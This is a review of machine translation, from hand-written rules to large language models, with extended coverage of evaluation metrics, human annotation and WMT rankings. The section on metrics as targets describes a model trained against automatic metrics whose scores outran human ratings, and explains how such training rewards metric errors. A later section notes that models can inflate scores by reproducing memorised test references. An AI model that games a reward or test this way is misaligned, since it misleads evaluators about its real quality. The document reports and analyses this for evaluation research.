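# Machine translation with large language models: old problems that persist and new ones

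## From hand-written rules to large language models

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one human language into another. Since the 1950s, researchers have built translation systems in four main ways. They first wrote rules by hand, then gathered statistics from translated texts, then trained neural networks on such texts. Most recently they have turned to large language models (LLMs), general-purpose models that learn to predict the next piece of a text and that translate when instructed to. *Machine Translation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ataman et al., 2025) reviews this history and presents no new experiments. It also covers evaluation, the preparation of training data, bias and hallucination (output that the source text does not support). The review treats each approach as a hypothesis about what translation requires, and describes each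 as solving some problems and raising others.

The German sentence *Heute gehe ich in den Park* ("Today I'm going to the park") shows how the approaches differ. Word for word, it reads "today go I in the park". A translator has to move the verb. They also have to change "in" to "to", because the article *den* marks movement towards the park (*dem* would mean the speaker is already inside it). Finally, they have to choose between "I go" and "I'm going", because German has a single form for both. The German text is the source, and English is the target language.

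### Rules

In 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver proposed that computers might translate using logical and cryptographic methods. Five years later IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated 60 Russian sentences into English (Balashov, 2025, *Translation in the Wild*).

The simplest rule-based programs, known as direct systems, look up each word in a bilingual dictionary and then apply reordering rules, such as one that turns "go I" into "I go". Transfer systems add grammar and work in three stages, which Hutchins's history *Machine Translation* describes. The park sentence would pass through them roughly as follows. Analysis identifies *gehe* as the first person singular of *gehen*, *ich* as its subject and *in den Park* as a phrase of direction. Transfer replaces this structure with an English one, using "go" for *gehen* and "to" for *in* plus an accusative.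 Generation then puts the words in English order and inflects them, producing "Today I go to the park". To get "I'm going", someone has to write a rule for when English uses the progressive.

An interlingua system converts the source into a representation of meaning that serves every language. It must resolve every ambiguity in the source, including those that the target language shares. Hutchins (1990) writes that by the late 1970s most researchers thought direct systems could not translate well and interlingua systems were too ambitious for the linguistics and computers of the day, and they placed their hopes in transfer systems.

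All of these systems needed experts to write dictionaries and grammars, and the experts could not write enough to cover the words and constructions found outside narrow subject areas. In 1966 the ALPAC report, which US funding agencies had commissioned, concluded that machine translation had not met expectations, and research funding shrank. Ataman and colleagues note that rule-based systems are still used for many languages that have too little text to train any other kind.

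### Statistics from translated texts

From the late 1980s researchers at IBM tried to do without the grammars. They used parallel data, meaning texts in one language paired, sentence by sentence, with their translations in another. For a German sentence $f$, such a system searches for the English sentence

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} P(e)\,P(f \mid e).$$

Bayes' rule justifies splitting the problem into two factors. The translation model, $P(f \mid e)$, estimates how likely the German is as a translation of the English, and is trained on parallel data. The language model, $P(e)$, estimates how natural the English is, and needs only English text for training.

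Parallel data pair up sentences but don't show which word translates which. The IBM researchers inferred these links, called word alignments, with the expectation–maximisation algorithm. At the start, every English word in the paired sentence counts as an equally good match for *Park*. Over many sentence pairs, "park" appears opposite *Park* more often than "today" does, so its probability rises. That narrows the options for the remaining words, and the algorithm repeats the estimate until the probabilities barely change.

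Phrase-based systems, the dominant kind in the 2000s, used these alignments to extract longer units. Their phrase table might list "today" for *heute*, "I'm going" for *gehe ich* and "to the park" for *in den Park*, each with a probability. To translate, the program searched for the combination of phrases with the best total score, based on the phrase probabilities, the language model and a penalty for moving phrases far from their original position. It needed no hand-written rule for the English progressive, because it chose "I'm going" if translators had used it often enough in similar contexts.

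Phrase-based systems had trouble when words that belong together were far apart. In *Heute bin ich mit meiner Schwester in den Park gegangen* ("Today I went to the park with my sister"), the two halves of the verb, *bin* and *gegangen*, are separated by most of the sentence. A system that translates *bin ich* by itself is likely to write "I am". *Enhancing sLLM Translation for the Construction Domain via Fine-tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) attributes this weakness to treating phrases as independent units, which leads to fragmented output between languages with very different word order, such as Korean and English. Phrase-based systems also often copied words missing from their training data into the output, which was ugly but made the error obvious to readers.

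### Neural networks trained to translate

In 2014 researchers introduced neural networks that learned the whole task of translation from parallel data, and by 2016 Google and Microsoft had switched their translation services to them. Such a network, trained only to translate, is called a dedicated translation model. It usually consists of an encoder and a decoder.

Before either can work, a program cuts the text into tokens. A network has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries, which cannot hold every word of a language, so the usual solution is to use subword tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so that common words end up whole and rare ones in pieces. The German *choreographiertes* ("choreographed") becomes *chore*, *ograph* and *iertes*. With such pieces, a model can process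 and produce words that never occurred in its training data. However, the cuts follow frequency rather than grammar, and Ataman and colleagues link them to errors in word forms.

The encoder turns each source token into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects both the token and the words around it. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, given the source and the tokens it has already produced.

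Early versions compressed the entire source sentence into one vector of fixed size and translated long sentences poorly. Attention removed this bottleneck. At each step, the network computes a weight for every source position, with the weights adding up to one, and passes the decoder the weighted average of the encoder's vectors. When the decoder is about to produce "park", most of the weight should fall on *Park*. The transformer, an architecture from 2017, also uses attention within each sentence, in place of recurrent networks that process words in sequence. It has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute separate sets of weights.

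Training works on one objective. For a source sentence $x$ and a human translation $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model assigns the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

and training adjusts the network's parameters to make the logarithm of this probability, summed over all the sentence pairs, as large as possible. For the park sentence the factors are the probability of "Today" given the German, then of "I" given the German and "Today", and so on to the full stop.

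During training, the earlier tokens in this formula come from the human translation. When the model is translating, they come from its own output, so one early mistake can lead to a situation that training didn't cover. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Ataman and colleagues count it among the causes of hallucination.

Neural translation was far more fluent than phrase-based translation and much better at word order. But it needed a great deal of parallel data, and it introduced a new kind of error in which a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) gives a German example in which police *einkesselte* (closed in on) a man. The phrase-based system left the unfamiliar verb in German, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed him", an error that a reader without German has no way to notice.

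### Translation as text continuation

Most LLMs are decoder-only transformers, which have no separate encoder and process all text as a single stream of tokens. To get a translation, the user supplies a prompt for the model to continue. A minimal prompt is "German: Heute gehe ich in den Park. English:", and the most probable continuation is an English version of the sentence. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2025) cites research in which a template like this, which adds only the two language names to the source sentence, gave the best results overall.

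The formula above still holds, with the prompt in place of $x$. The vectors for the source words now reflect only what comes before them, whereas an encoder uses the whole sentence. The larger change is in the training, where fidelity to a source is never an explicit goal. An LLM learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and articles, most of them in English, and, as Balashov points out, nothing in that process marks one passage as the translation of another.

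Why this produces a competent translator is only partly understood. A tiny share of the training documents, such as bilingual abstracts and language textbooks, contain translations. Balashov hypothesizes that LLMs learn both "locally", from an original and its translation that occur close together, and "globally", from texts in different languages that describe the same things in unconnected parts of the internet. The hypothesis is plausible, but Balashov says it still needs testing.

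Users can steer the model's continuation by placing a few sample translations, called in-context examples, in the prompt. This does not change the model's parameters. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses lets users simply write "Translate this into English". Without it, a model may translate the sentence and then keep writing.

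### Six challenges, and a retest with Llama 2

In 2017 neural systems were replacing phrase-based ones, and Koehn and Knowles set out to measure where the new technology still fell short. They compared a recurrent encoder-decoder with attention against a phrase-based system, mainly on German–English and English–Spanish. Their data came from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks compare systems on new test texts, and from OPUS, a public collection of parallel data. They described six challenges:

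1. Domain mismatch: a system trained on one kind of text, such as medical documents, does badly on another, such as film subtitles.
2. Amount of training data: neural systems needed far more parallel data than phrase-based ones before they became usable, and then overtook them.
3. Rare words, where the neural system did slightly better overall but had trouble with heavily inflected words, especially verbs.
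4. Long sentences: the neural system fell behind above roughly 60 subword tokens.
5. Word alignment: attention did not always link an output word to the source word it translates.
6. Beam search: a decoder can keep several partial translations alive at each step and extend the most probable ones, yet keeping more of them eventually made the translations worse.

Koehn and Knowles attributed many of these challenges to neural models behaving unreliably when conditions differ from those in training. They also named a seventh challenge, which they did not test. It is hard to explain why a neural model chooses a particular word, because the choice depends on large matrices of numbers.

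The list became a standard yardstick. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) still describes the six as active research problems, despite clear progress on alignment and rare words.

In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on the same list of problems. They fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, to translate from German to English. The fine-tuning data combined general instructions with between 10,000 and 20 million sentence pairs, sampled from WMT's 2023 collection. For comparison, they trained encoder-decoder transformers from scratch. They tested the models on WMT's 2023 texts and, for the domain experiments, on OPUS. They scored the translations automatically with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and COMET, a neural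 metric trained to predict human quality ratings.

In their summary, Pang and colleagues replaced beam search with inference efficiency, meaning the time and computation a translation takes. They also added two problems specific to LLMs, which they examined with additional languages and with literary texts.

| Challenge | Encoder-decoder models | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | Unresolved | Unresolved |
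| Amount of parallel data | Unresolved | Largely addressed |
| Rare words | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Long sentences | Unresolved | Largely addressed |
| Word alignment from attention | Largely addressed | Unresolved |
| Inference efficiency (in place of beam search) | Largely addressed | Unresolved |
| Uneven coverage of languages in pretraining | Not rated | Unresolved |
| Automatic scores that diverge from human judgement | Not rated | Unresolved |

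Llama 2 is several generations behind the LLMs of late 2026, and it was small even for its time. The favourable findings probably hold for stronger successors, but the unfavourable ones need fresh evidence. Size alone did not fix the weaknesses, though, since the 13-billion-parameter version did worse than the 7-billion one on rare words. German to English is also an easy case for a model whose training text was about 90% English. Most of the table's results come from Llama 2 after the researchers fine-tuned it on translations, and it may behave differently from a general assistant prompted to translate.

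### What became of word alignment

In a phrase-based system, developers used word alignment to trace errors. If the output contained a wrong word, a developer could find the source phrase behind it, look up the entry in the phrase table and see which training sentences had supplied it. Alignment could also reveal possible omissions, where a source word had no counterpart in the output, and show a developer which output word to replace with a required dictionary translation.

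Neural models have no phrase table, so the attention weights seemed a natural substitute. Koehn and Knowles compared them with the output of fast-align, a conventional alignment program. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the highest attention weight matched fast-align's choice for 73 to 78% of output words. From German to English, the figure was 15%. In that direction, the attention was one position off throughout the sentence, although the translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. This may be partly because every encoder vector also contains information about the neighbouring words, so a decoder can get what it needs from an adjacent position. Later researchers extracted usable alignments from encoder-decoder attention, which is why the entry in the table is favourable.

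The same idea failed with Llama 2. Pang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model the German sentence *Heute gehe ich in den Park* with its English translation and averaged the attention weights over all 32 layers. Nearly every English token, including "Today" and "park", had its greatest weight on the German word *in*. They relate this to earlier work which found that LLMs gather information from many tokens into a single "anchor" token and then draw on that token. They concluded that one cannot extract alignments from an LLM's attention weights.

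One sentence and an average were too little evidence for that conclusion, because attention heads do different things. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some heads concentrate on source words, some react to cues such as a language name or a colon, and others spread their weight evenly over the context. Averaging all of them can easily hide the few that align words. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found such heads in every LLM they studied. These heads are a small fraction of the total and largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply damaged translation, while removing other heads at random had little effect, which is much better evidence than a picture of attention weights.

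*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses such heads for simultaneous speech translation, where a system has to decide whether it has received enough of the source to commit to the next word. It reads eight selected heads per language pair in Gemma, Google's open model. Its measurements also show why the signal is faint. In an encoder-decoder, the decoder's attention to the source adds up to 100% by construction, but in 78 diagnostic examples from the Gemma system, only 17% of the attention from newly drafted text fell on the source, and 81% went elsewhere in the prompt.

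An alignment shows which source word an output word corresponds to, but not why the model wrote "stabbed". Explaining that choice was the seventh challenge, and Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) began to address it in *Translation Heads*. They ran models on prompts with sound in-context examples and on corrupted prompts, whose sample translations were either in the wrong languages or unrelated to their sources. Then they copied the activity of one head at a time from the sound run into the corrupted one and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. Across 20 translation directions, fewer than 1% of heads made a marked difference. The heads that carried the choice of target language were mostly separate from those that carried the meaning of the sentence. When the researchers disabled the language heads, the models lost the ability to answer in the right language.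 These results locate two parts of the task inside the network, but they don't yet explain why a model chooses a particular wrong word.

All of these methods require access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the leading commercial LLMs do not offer. To align a closed model's output with its source, a user can run a conventional aligner on the finished translation or ask an LLM to mark the corresponding words. *AlignAtt4LLM* chose its eight heads by comparing Gemma's attention with word alignments generated by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

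## Measuring translation quality

Pang and colleagues listed the mismatch between automatic scores and human judgement among the problems that LLMs had not solved. This problem is much older than LLMs. Most sentences have many good translations, so a program cannot grade an output by checking it against a single correct answer. It can instead compare the output with a human translation, called the reference, or predict how a person would rate it. Human ratings are slower and more expensive to collect, and raters disagree with each other more than one might expect.

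### BLEU and the price of a paraphrase

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ neighbouring words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (An n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" gains nothing.) The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\right),$$

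where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. The first factor penalises outputs that are too short. The second is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The table shows scores for three possible translations of the German sentence *Heute bin ich mit meiner Schwester in den Park gegangen*, with the reference "Today I went to the park with my sister". The scores ignore capitals and the full stop. None of the translations is shorter than the reference, so the length penalty does not apply.

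| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today I am gone to the park with my sister | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 3/7 | 58 |
| My sister and I went to the park today | 8/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 53 |
| Today I went to the park without my sister | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 66 |

"My sister and I went to the park today" is a good translation, but when scored by n-gram overlap with the reference, it ranks below a word-for-word rendering with broken grammar and even further below a sentence that says the sister wasn't there. Moving two phrases breaks up the longer n-grams, whereas changing "with" to "without" affects only a few of them.

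BLEU is designed for whole test sets. It pools counts of matching word sequences from hundreds of sentences, so many chance differences in wording between the translations and the references cancel out. A system that regularly rephrases will still lose points throughout. A related metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of words, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less.

### People who mark errors

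Two protocols dominate human evaluation. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional translator marks each error in the text and assigns it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. Each error then lowers the score, typically by 5 points if it is major, 1 if it is minor and 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. In the table above, an annotator might deduct 1 point for "am gone", 5 for "without" and nothing for the paraphrase.

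ESA (Error Span Annotation) leaves out the error categories. Annotators mark minor and major errors, then score the whole segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. The guidelines describe 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. They collected two ratings of every ESA segment. To measure agreement, they also gave all the annotators of each language one identical task.

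Under both protocols, annotators mark only faults, so a good phrase earns no credit. This may be one reason why literary texts, which translators consider hard, received the highest scores at WMT25. For Serbian, a researcher re-annotated 40 documents and also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, had the largest share of these passages. They made up nearly 6% of its words, compared with about 4% for the human translation, but GemTrans also made many grammatical errors. The markings reflect one annotator's taste, but the difference might matter to a publisher of novels.

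Pang and colleagues compared MQM with BLEU on literary translation, computing BLEU over whole documents. The correlation was −0.53, so the systems that shared more wording with the reference tended to get worse ratings from people. But the comparison covered only three systems, and three pairs of random numbers produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 64% of the time. The result is consistent with the paraphrase example but adds little evidence.

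### How far annotators agree

At WMT25, the correlation between ESA annotators ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. It was 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) estimate in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The guidelines prescribe a score of zero for the wrong variety, so the annotators were agreeing on an easy decision. In Chinese, the annotators found fewer than one major error for every two segments, so they were probably disagreeing about small things.

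Almaghout and colleagues, who work at Apple, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between annotators and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Many researchers ask for at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On WMT data and on a private test set covering 70 language pairs, human annotators mostly fell short of that, especially with MQM's fine distinctions and in low-resource languages. The threshold comes from other fields and may be too strict for a task this subjective, as Almaghout and colleagues concede.

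Annotators' expertise also affects which errors they mark. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked three professional linguists to annotate each of 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. The linguists' agreement with each other was only 46%, measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of one annotator's marked errors that the other also marked) and recall (the same share in reverse). WMT's own annotators had marked just 12% of the errors that the linguists marked, and 27% of the severe ones. The linguists' more detailed protocol explains part of this gap, but it hardly explains why WMT's annotators missed so many severe errors.

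Averaging scores over hundreds of segments can still produce a sensible ranking of systems, because much of the noise in individual scores cancels out. But one annotator's score for one paragraph is weak evidence of how well that paragraph was translated.

### Metrics that learn from ratings

COMET replaces word matching with a neural network. A pretrained multilingual encoder turns the source, the output and the reference into three vectors. A smaller network computes a score $\hat{y}$ from these vectors and their differences and products. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error $(\hat{y}-y)^2$, where $y$ is the human rating of that translation. Because the vectors represent meaning as well as wording, a paraphrase can score well. CometKiwi is a form of quality estimation, meaning it needs no reference, so developers can use it on any text.

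A learned metric is limited by its training data. COMET-22, a widely used one, was trained largely on ratings from WMT's 2017 to 2019 campaigns, when the competing systems were dedicated translation models, whose typical faults differ from those of today's LLMs.

### LLMs as judges

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. Its prompt contains the source, the output and instructions resembling those for human annotators, and the model replies with a list of errors, a score or both. Results depend heavily on the prompt. Popov and colleagues tried several prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and F1 against their experts ranged from 27% to 39%. Long definitions of error types did worse than a brief instruction, unless the definitions came with examples. Adding sample annotations from WMT made the judge worse, but adding samples that several experts had agreed on made it better.

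The researchers' best design combines the findings of three LLMs. It reached an F1 of 52%, compared with 46% between experts, at about a twentieth of the cost. Its choice of the better of two translations matched the experts' choice 69% of the time, compared with 75% for another expert. The researchers chose the design using the same 600 translations they tested it on, which makes these results look somewhat better than they should, but a simpler version also performed well on five other language pairs.

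Almaghout and colleagues report less encouraging results. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B with a single prompt each, and with reasoning switched off or set low for the three open models. They compared ESA scores in 44 combinations of language pair and domain. Gemini performed best, but its scores matched human scores significantly better than human scores matched each other in only 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20. These models are weaker than GPT-5.4, which Popov and colleagues used in their main comparison, and the prompts were less elaborate. The two studies suggest that a carefully built judge can match experts in a well-resourced language pair, but that a mid-range model with a quick prompt probably can't do so in an arbitrary language.

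### Which metrics agree with people?

Every year WMT tests the metrics themselves. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared them with human ratings in two ways. For each pair of translation systems, they measured how closely the statistical confidence that one was better, computed from the metric's scores, matched the confidence computed from human ratings. For segments, they counted how often the metric gave the same result as an annotator when comparing two translations of the same source: first better, second better or tied. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs. The middle column of figures leaves out translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them on metrics.

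| Metric | What it receives | Whole systems | Without tuned systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | source, output | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word vectors) | output, reference | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | output, reference | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | output, reference | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | source, output, reference | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
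| CometKiwi-22 | source, output | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Control metric | output only | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Control metric | source only | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

A metric that receives only the source cannot tell two systems apart, so a value of about 0.5 in the system columns means that a metric gives no information about which system is better. GPT-4.1 was good at ranking systems but poor at ranking individual segments, where simple comparisons with a reference did better. This reversed the findings of recent years, and Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why. The texts were harder and longer than before, and the languages were more varied.

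I find the control metrics in the table hard to ignore because one that never receives the source text beat CometKiwi, which is designed to compare a translation with its source.

 Much of what it measures may be fluency.

A lead on a metric can also be too small to reliably predict a difference in human ratings. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points is usually enough to pass a significance test on BLEU itself, but that the gap must be 3 points for 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly in the same direction. The gap needed for the same confidence is 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 points out of 100 for GPT-4.1 as judge.

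The findings paper for the task's 2026 edition is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. If that is right, good automatic evaluation does not require paying for a large commercial LLM.

### How a metric stops working as a target

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters built on Tencent's Hunyuan, came first in WMT25's automatic ranking for every language pair with human evaluation except English–Bhojpuri. Human judges placed it considerably lower, although it tied for the top in Italian and Korean. It shared places 8 to 12 in Japanese and 11 to 16 in Egyptian Arabic. The automatic metrics overestimated its quality, but it was still the best open model of its size class in 10 language pairs.

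Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding translations that scored well on XCOMET-XXL, a relative of COMET, and with an LLM judge. For most languages, the automatic ranking combined a smaller version of XCOMET with two other trained metrics and two LLM judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) lists the separate scores, which show where the advantage came from. The table compares the model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and higher is better in every row.

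| Score | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Human ESA score | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

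All three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, while both LLM judges and the human annotators favoured Gemini. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training signal may explain the discrepancy, but we would expect this pattern if it does. The pattern also shows that using a different metric from the same family does little to avoid the discrepancy.

The mechanism needs no cheating. Suppose a metric's score is $M = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the true quality and $E$ the metric's error, with an average of zero. If the two are independent and normally distributed, then among outputs with score $M$ the expected gain in quality over the average is

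$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(M-\bar{M}).$$

When translation quality and metric error vary equally among candidates, on average half of a candidate's score advantage is error. A system that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one therefore selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. Training on the metric repeats this selection many thousands of times, and the model can learn to produce whatever the metric systematically overrates, so that the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving.

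Tuning systems to a metric can also make the metric look less reliable than it is. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned to it, COMET-22's agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

### Omissions, wrong varieties and scripts

Language models used to judge translations will miss many omissions, because missing text leaves nothing in the output to mark. People overlook omissions too. In the WMT23 data that Almaghout and colleagues used, the F1 between two human annotators was 0.36 for omissions. Measured against the human annotations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.30, and the other three models scored between 0.06 and 0.15. For additions, the F1 was 0.26 between the annotators and 0.11 to 0.21 for the models.

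Trained metrics give lower scores to translations with large omissions. Kocmi and colleagues used CometKiwi-XL to score reference translations before and after cutting them short. The complete translations averaged 0.55, which fell to 0.45 without the last quarter and 0.38 without the last half. Replacing the first quarter of a translation with untranslated source text lowered the score about as much as deleting it. A missing "not" is a far smaller change, and this experiment doesn't show whether the metric would detect it. The WMT26 programme includes a pre-registered audit of how differently metrics treat omissions and additions.

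LLM judges failed badly on Egyptian Arabic. Despite instructions to give zero for the wrong variety, they gave high scores to accurate translations into Modern Standard Arabic, and their agreement with human ratings was negative. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could at least detect disastrous translations (those with an ESA score below 10), using the most favourable cut-off for each metric. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, Claude 4 reached 73% and BLEU 18%. For Egyptian Arabic, the best automatic metrics reached 84%, but a control metric that receives only the source reached 76%, because so many outputs were disastrous that flagging every output works nearly as well.

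Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin script, and WMT25 asked for Cyrillic. One system, UvA-MT, wrote 96% of its words in Latin script and still ranked near the top in the automatic evaluation. The human annotators noticed but scored inconsistently, giving Latin-script segments anywhere from 10 to 90. A few lines of code that count Cyrillic letters would have detected the wrong script.

Scripts also distort COMET scores. COMET's encoder splits text into subword tokens, and it breaks scripts that were rare in its training data into more and smaller pieces, which it represents less well. Equally good translations into two languages can therefore receive different scores. At WMT26, Salvin and Hingmire presented a diagnosis of this bias for Indian languages and a correction. Until such corrections are routine, COMET scores of 0.80 for Hindi and 0.85 for German don't show which translation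 is better.

### Weak references and leaked tests

The quality of human reference translations varies. At WMT25, professional translations reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In English–Chinese, annotators preferred the output of ten systems to the human version. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference penalises the systems that improve on it. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs with strong and weak references, and found that agreement with human rankings was about 0.15 lower for BLEU and chrF where the references were weak. For COMET-22 the drop was 0.04, and several LLM judges, which use no reference, did better.

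A newer problem is that test texts can leak into training data. Developers of dedicated translation models usually knew which sentence pairs they had trained on, but an LLM's training data may include a large part of the public web, and with it old test sets and their references. A model that has memorised a reference can score well by reproducing it, without translating any better. WMT therefore collects recent texts each year. The English sources for 2025 included opinion pieces from February and a story from April. But the organisers then publish the sources, references and human ratings, so they may end up in the training data of later models.

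Leaked test data can also make LLM judges look more accurate than they are. Almaghout and colleagues warn that their four LLMs may have been trained on the WMT23 annotations, which would inflate the models' agreement with people. Their private test set avoids that problem, but nobody else can check the results.

### Choosing an evaluation

Human ratings and automatic scores work best in combination. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a small sample of human ratings to correct a metric's bias. To compare two systems, they estimate the difference in quality as

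$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda\,\bar{m}_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\bar{h} - \lambda\,\bar{m}_{\text{rated}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difference in human scores on the rated segments, $\bar{m}$ is the average difference in metric scores on the rated or unrated segments, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the metric. Suppose that on 100 paragraphs, people score system A 2 points higher than system B, while the metric scores it 5 points higher. The metric then overestimates A's lead by 3 points. If the metric scores A 4 points higher on 800 further paragraphs, the corrected estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is $4 - 3 = 1$ point.

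On WMT data from 2022 to 2024, 95% confidence intervals based only on an LLM judge contained the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time. Intervals corrected with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone. The correction reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the judge's differences and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by about 36%.

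How much of this is worth doing depends on what a bad translation would cost:

1. In every case, test on a few hundred paragraphs of the kind the system will translate, preferably unpublished. Check automatically for the wrong language or script, copied source text and suspiciously short outputs. Ask a native speaker to look at twenty outputs, which is enough to expose a wrong dialect.
2. For rough reading or for comparing two prompts, use an LLM judge that played no part in training the system or selecting its outputs. Add chrF if there are good references, and treat small gaps as ties. In a low-resource language, go straight to human ratings.
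3. To choose a system for customers or publication, have bilingual annotators rate both systems on the same 100 to 200 randomly chosen paragraphs, using ESA. Extend the sample with a metric, corrected as above.
4. Where an error could injure someone or create legal liability, employ translators who know the subject, use MQM with two annotators per paragraph, and report major errors separately from the average. Even an excellent average does not clear an individual text, so a qualified translator should check each one before anyone relies on it.

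## Choosing between a dedicated translation model and a large language model

Someone who needs machine translation can use a dedicated translation model, a general LLM, or an LLM fine-tuned for translation. The best public evidence for comparing them comes from WMT's general translation task, whose organisers collect translations from competing teams, commercial services and professional translators, and have people rate them.

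### How LLMs took over the rankings

In 2023 the WMT organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and concluded that LLMs were "here but not quite there yet". In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in 9 of 11 language pairs.

By 2025, most competing teams were fine-tuning an open LLM, usually Qwen, EuroLLM or Gemma. Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems in that year's task. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added 20 LLMs, three anonymised commercial services and NLLB, a dedicated model from Meta. Only three of the entries that described their approach relied on an encoder-decoder alone, and none of the three reached the human evaluation.

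Annotators could not rate every system, so the organisers used automatic metrics to pick about 18 for each language pair, reserving eight places for open models of at most 20 billion parameters. A good system that the metrics underrated could therefore miss the human evaluation.

### Harder texts and whole documents

When most systems translate a text well, their scores are close together and the ranking depends on noise. For 2025 the organisers looked for difficult texts using sentinel-src-25, an estimator that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They scored each paragraph, averaged the scores over each document and kept the hardest documents, after checking by hand that these weren't just garbled.

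For speech, they started with about 2,700 YouTube videos per language and cut a clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each. Difficulty sampling removed 90% of the clips, and manual checks removed about two thirds of the rest. They also used difficulty sampling for news and social media, but had too few texts of other kinds to be selective. Finally, they gave annotators only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most.

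These choices make it easier to tell good systems apart. The scores also come from unusually hard material, so a score of 85 in 2025 does not indicate a worse translation than a score of 90 in 2024.

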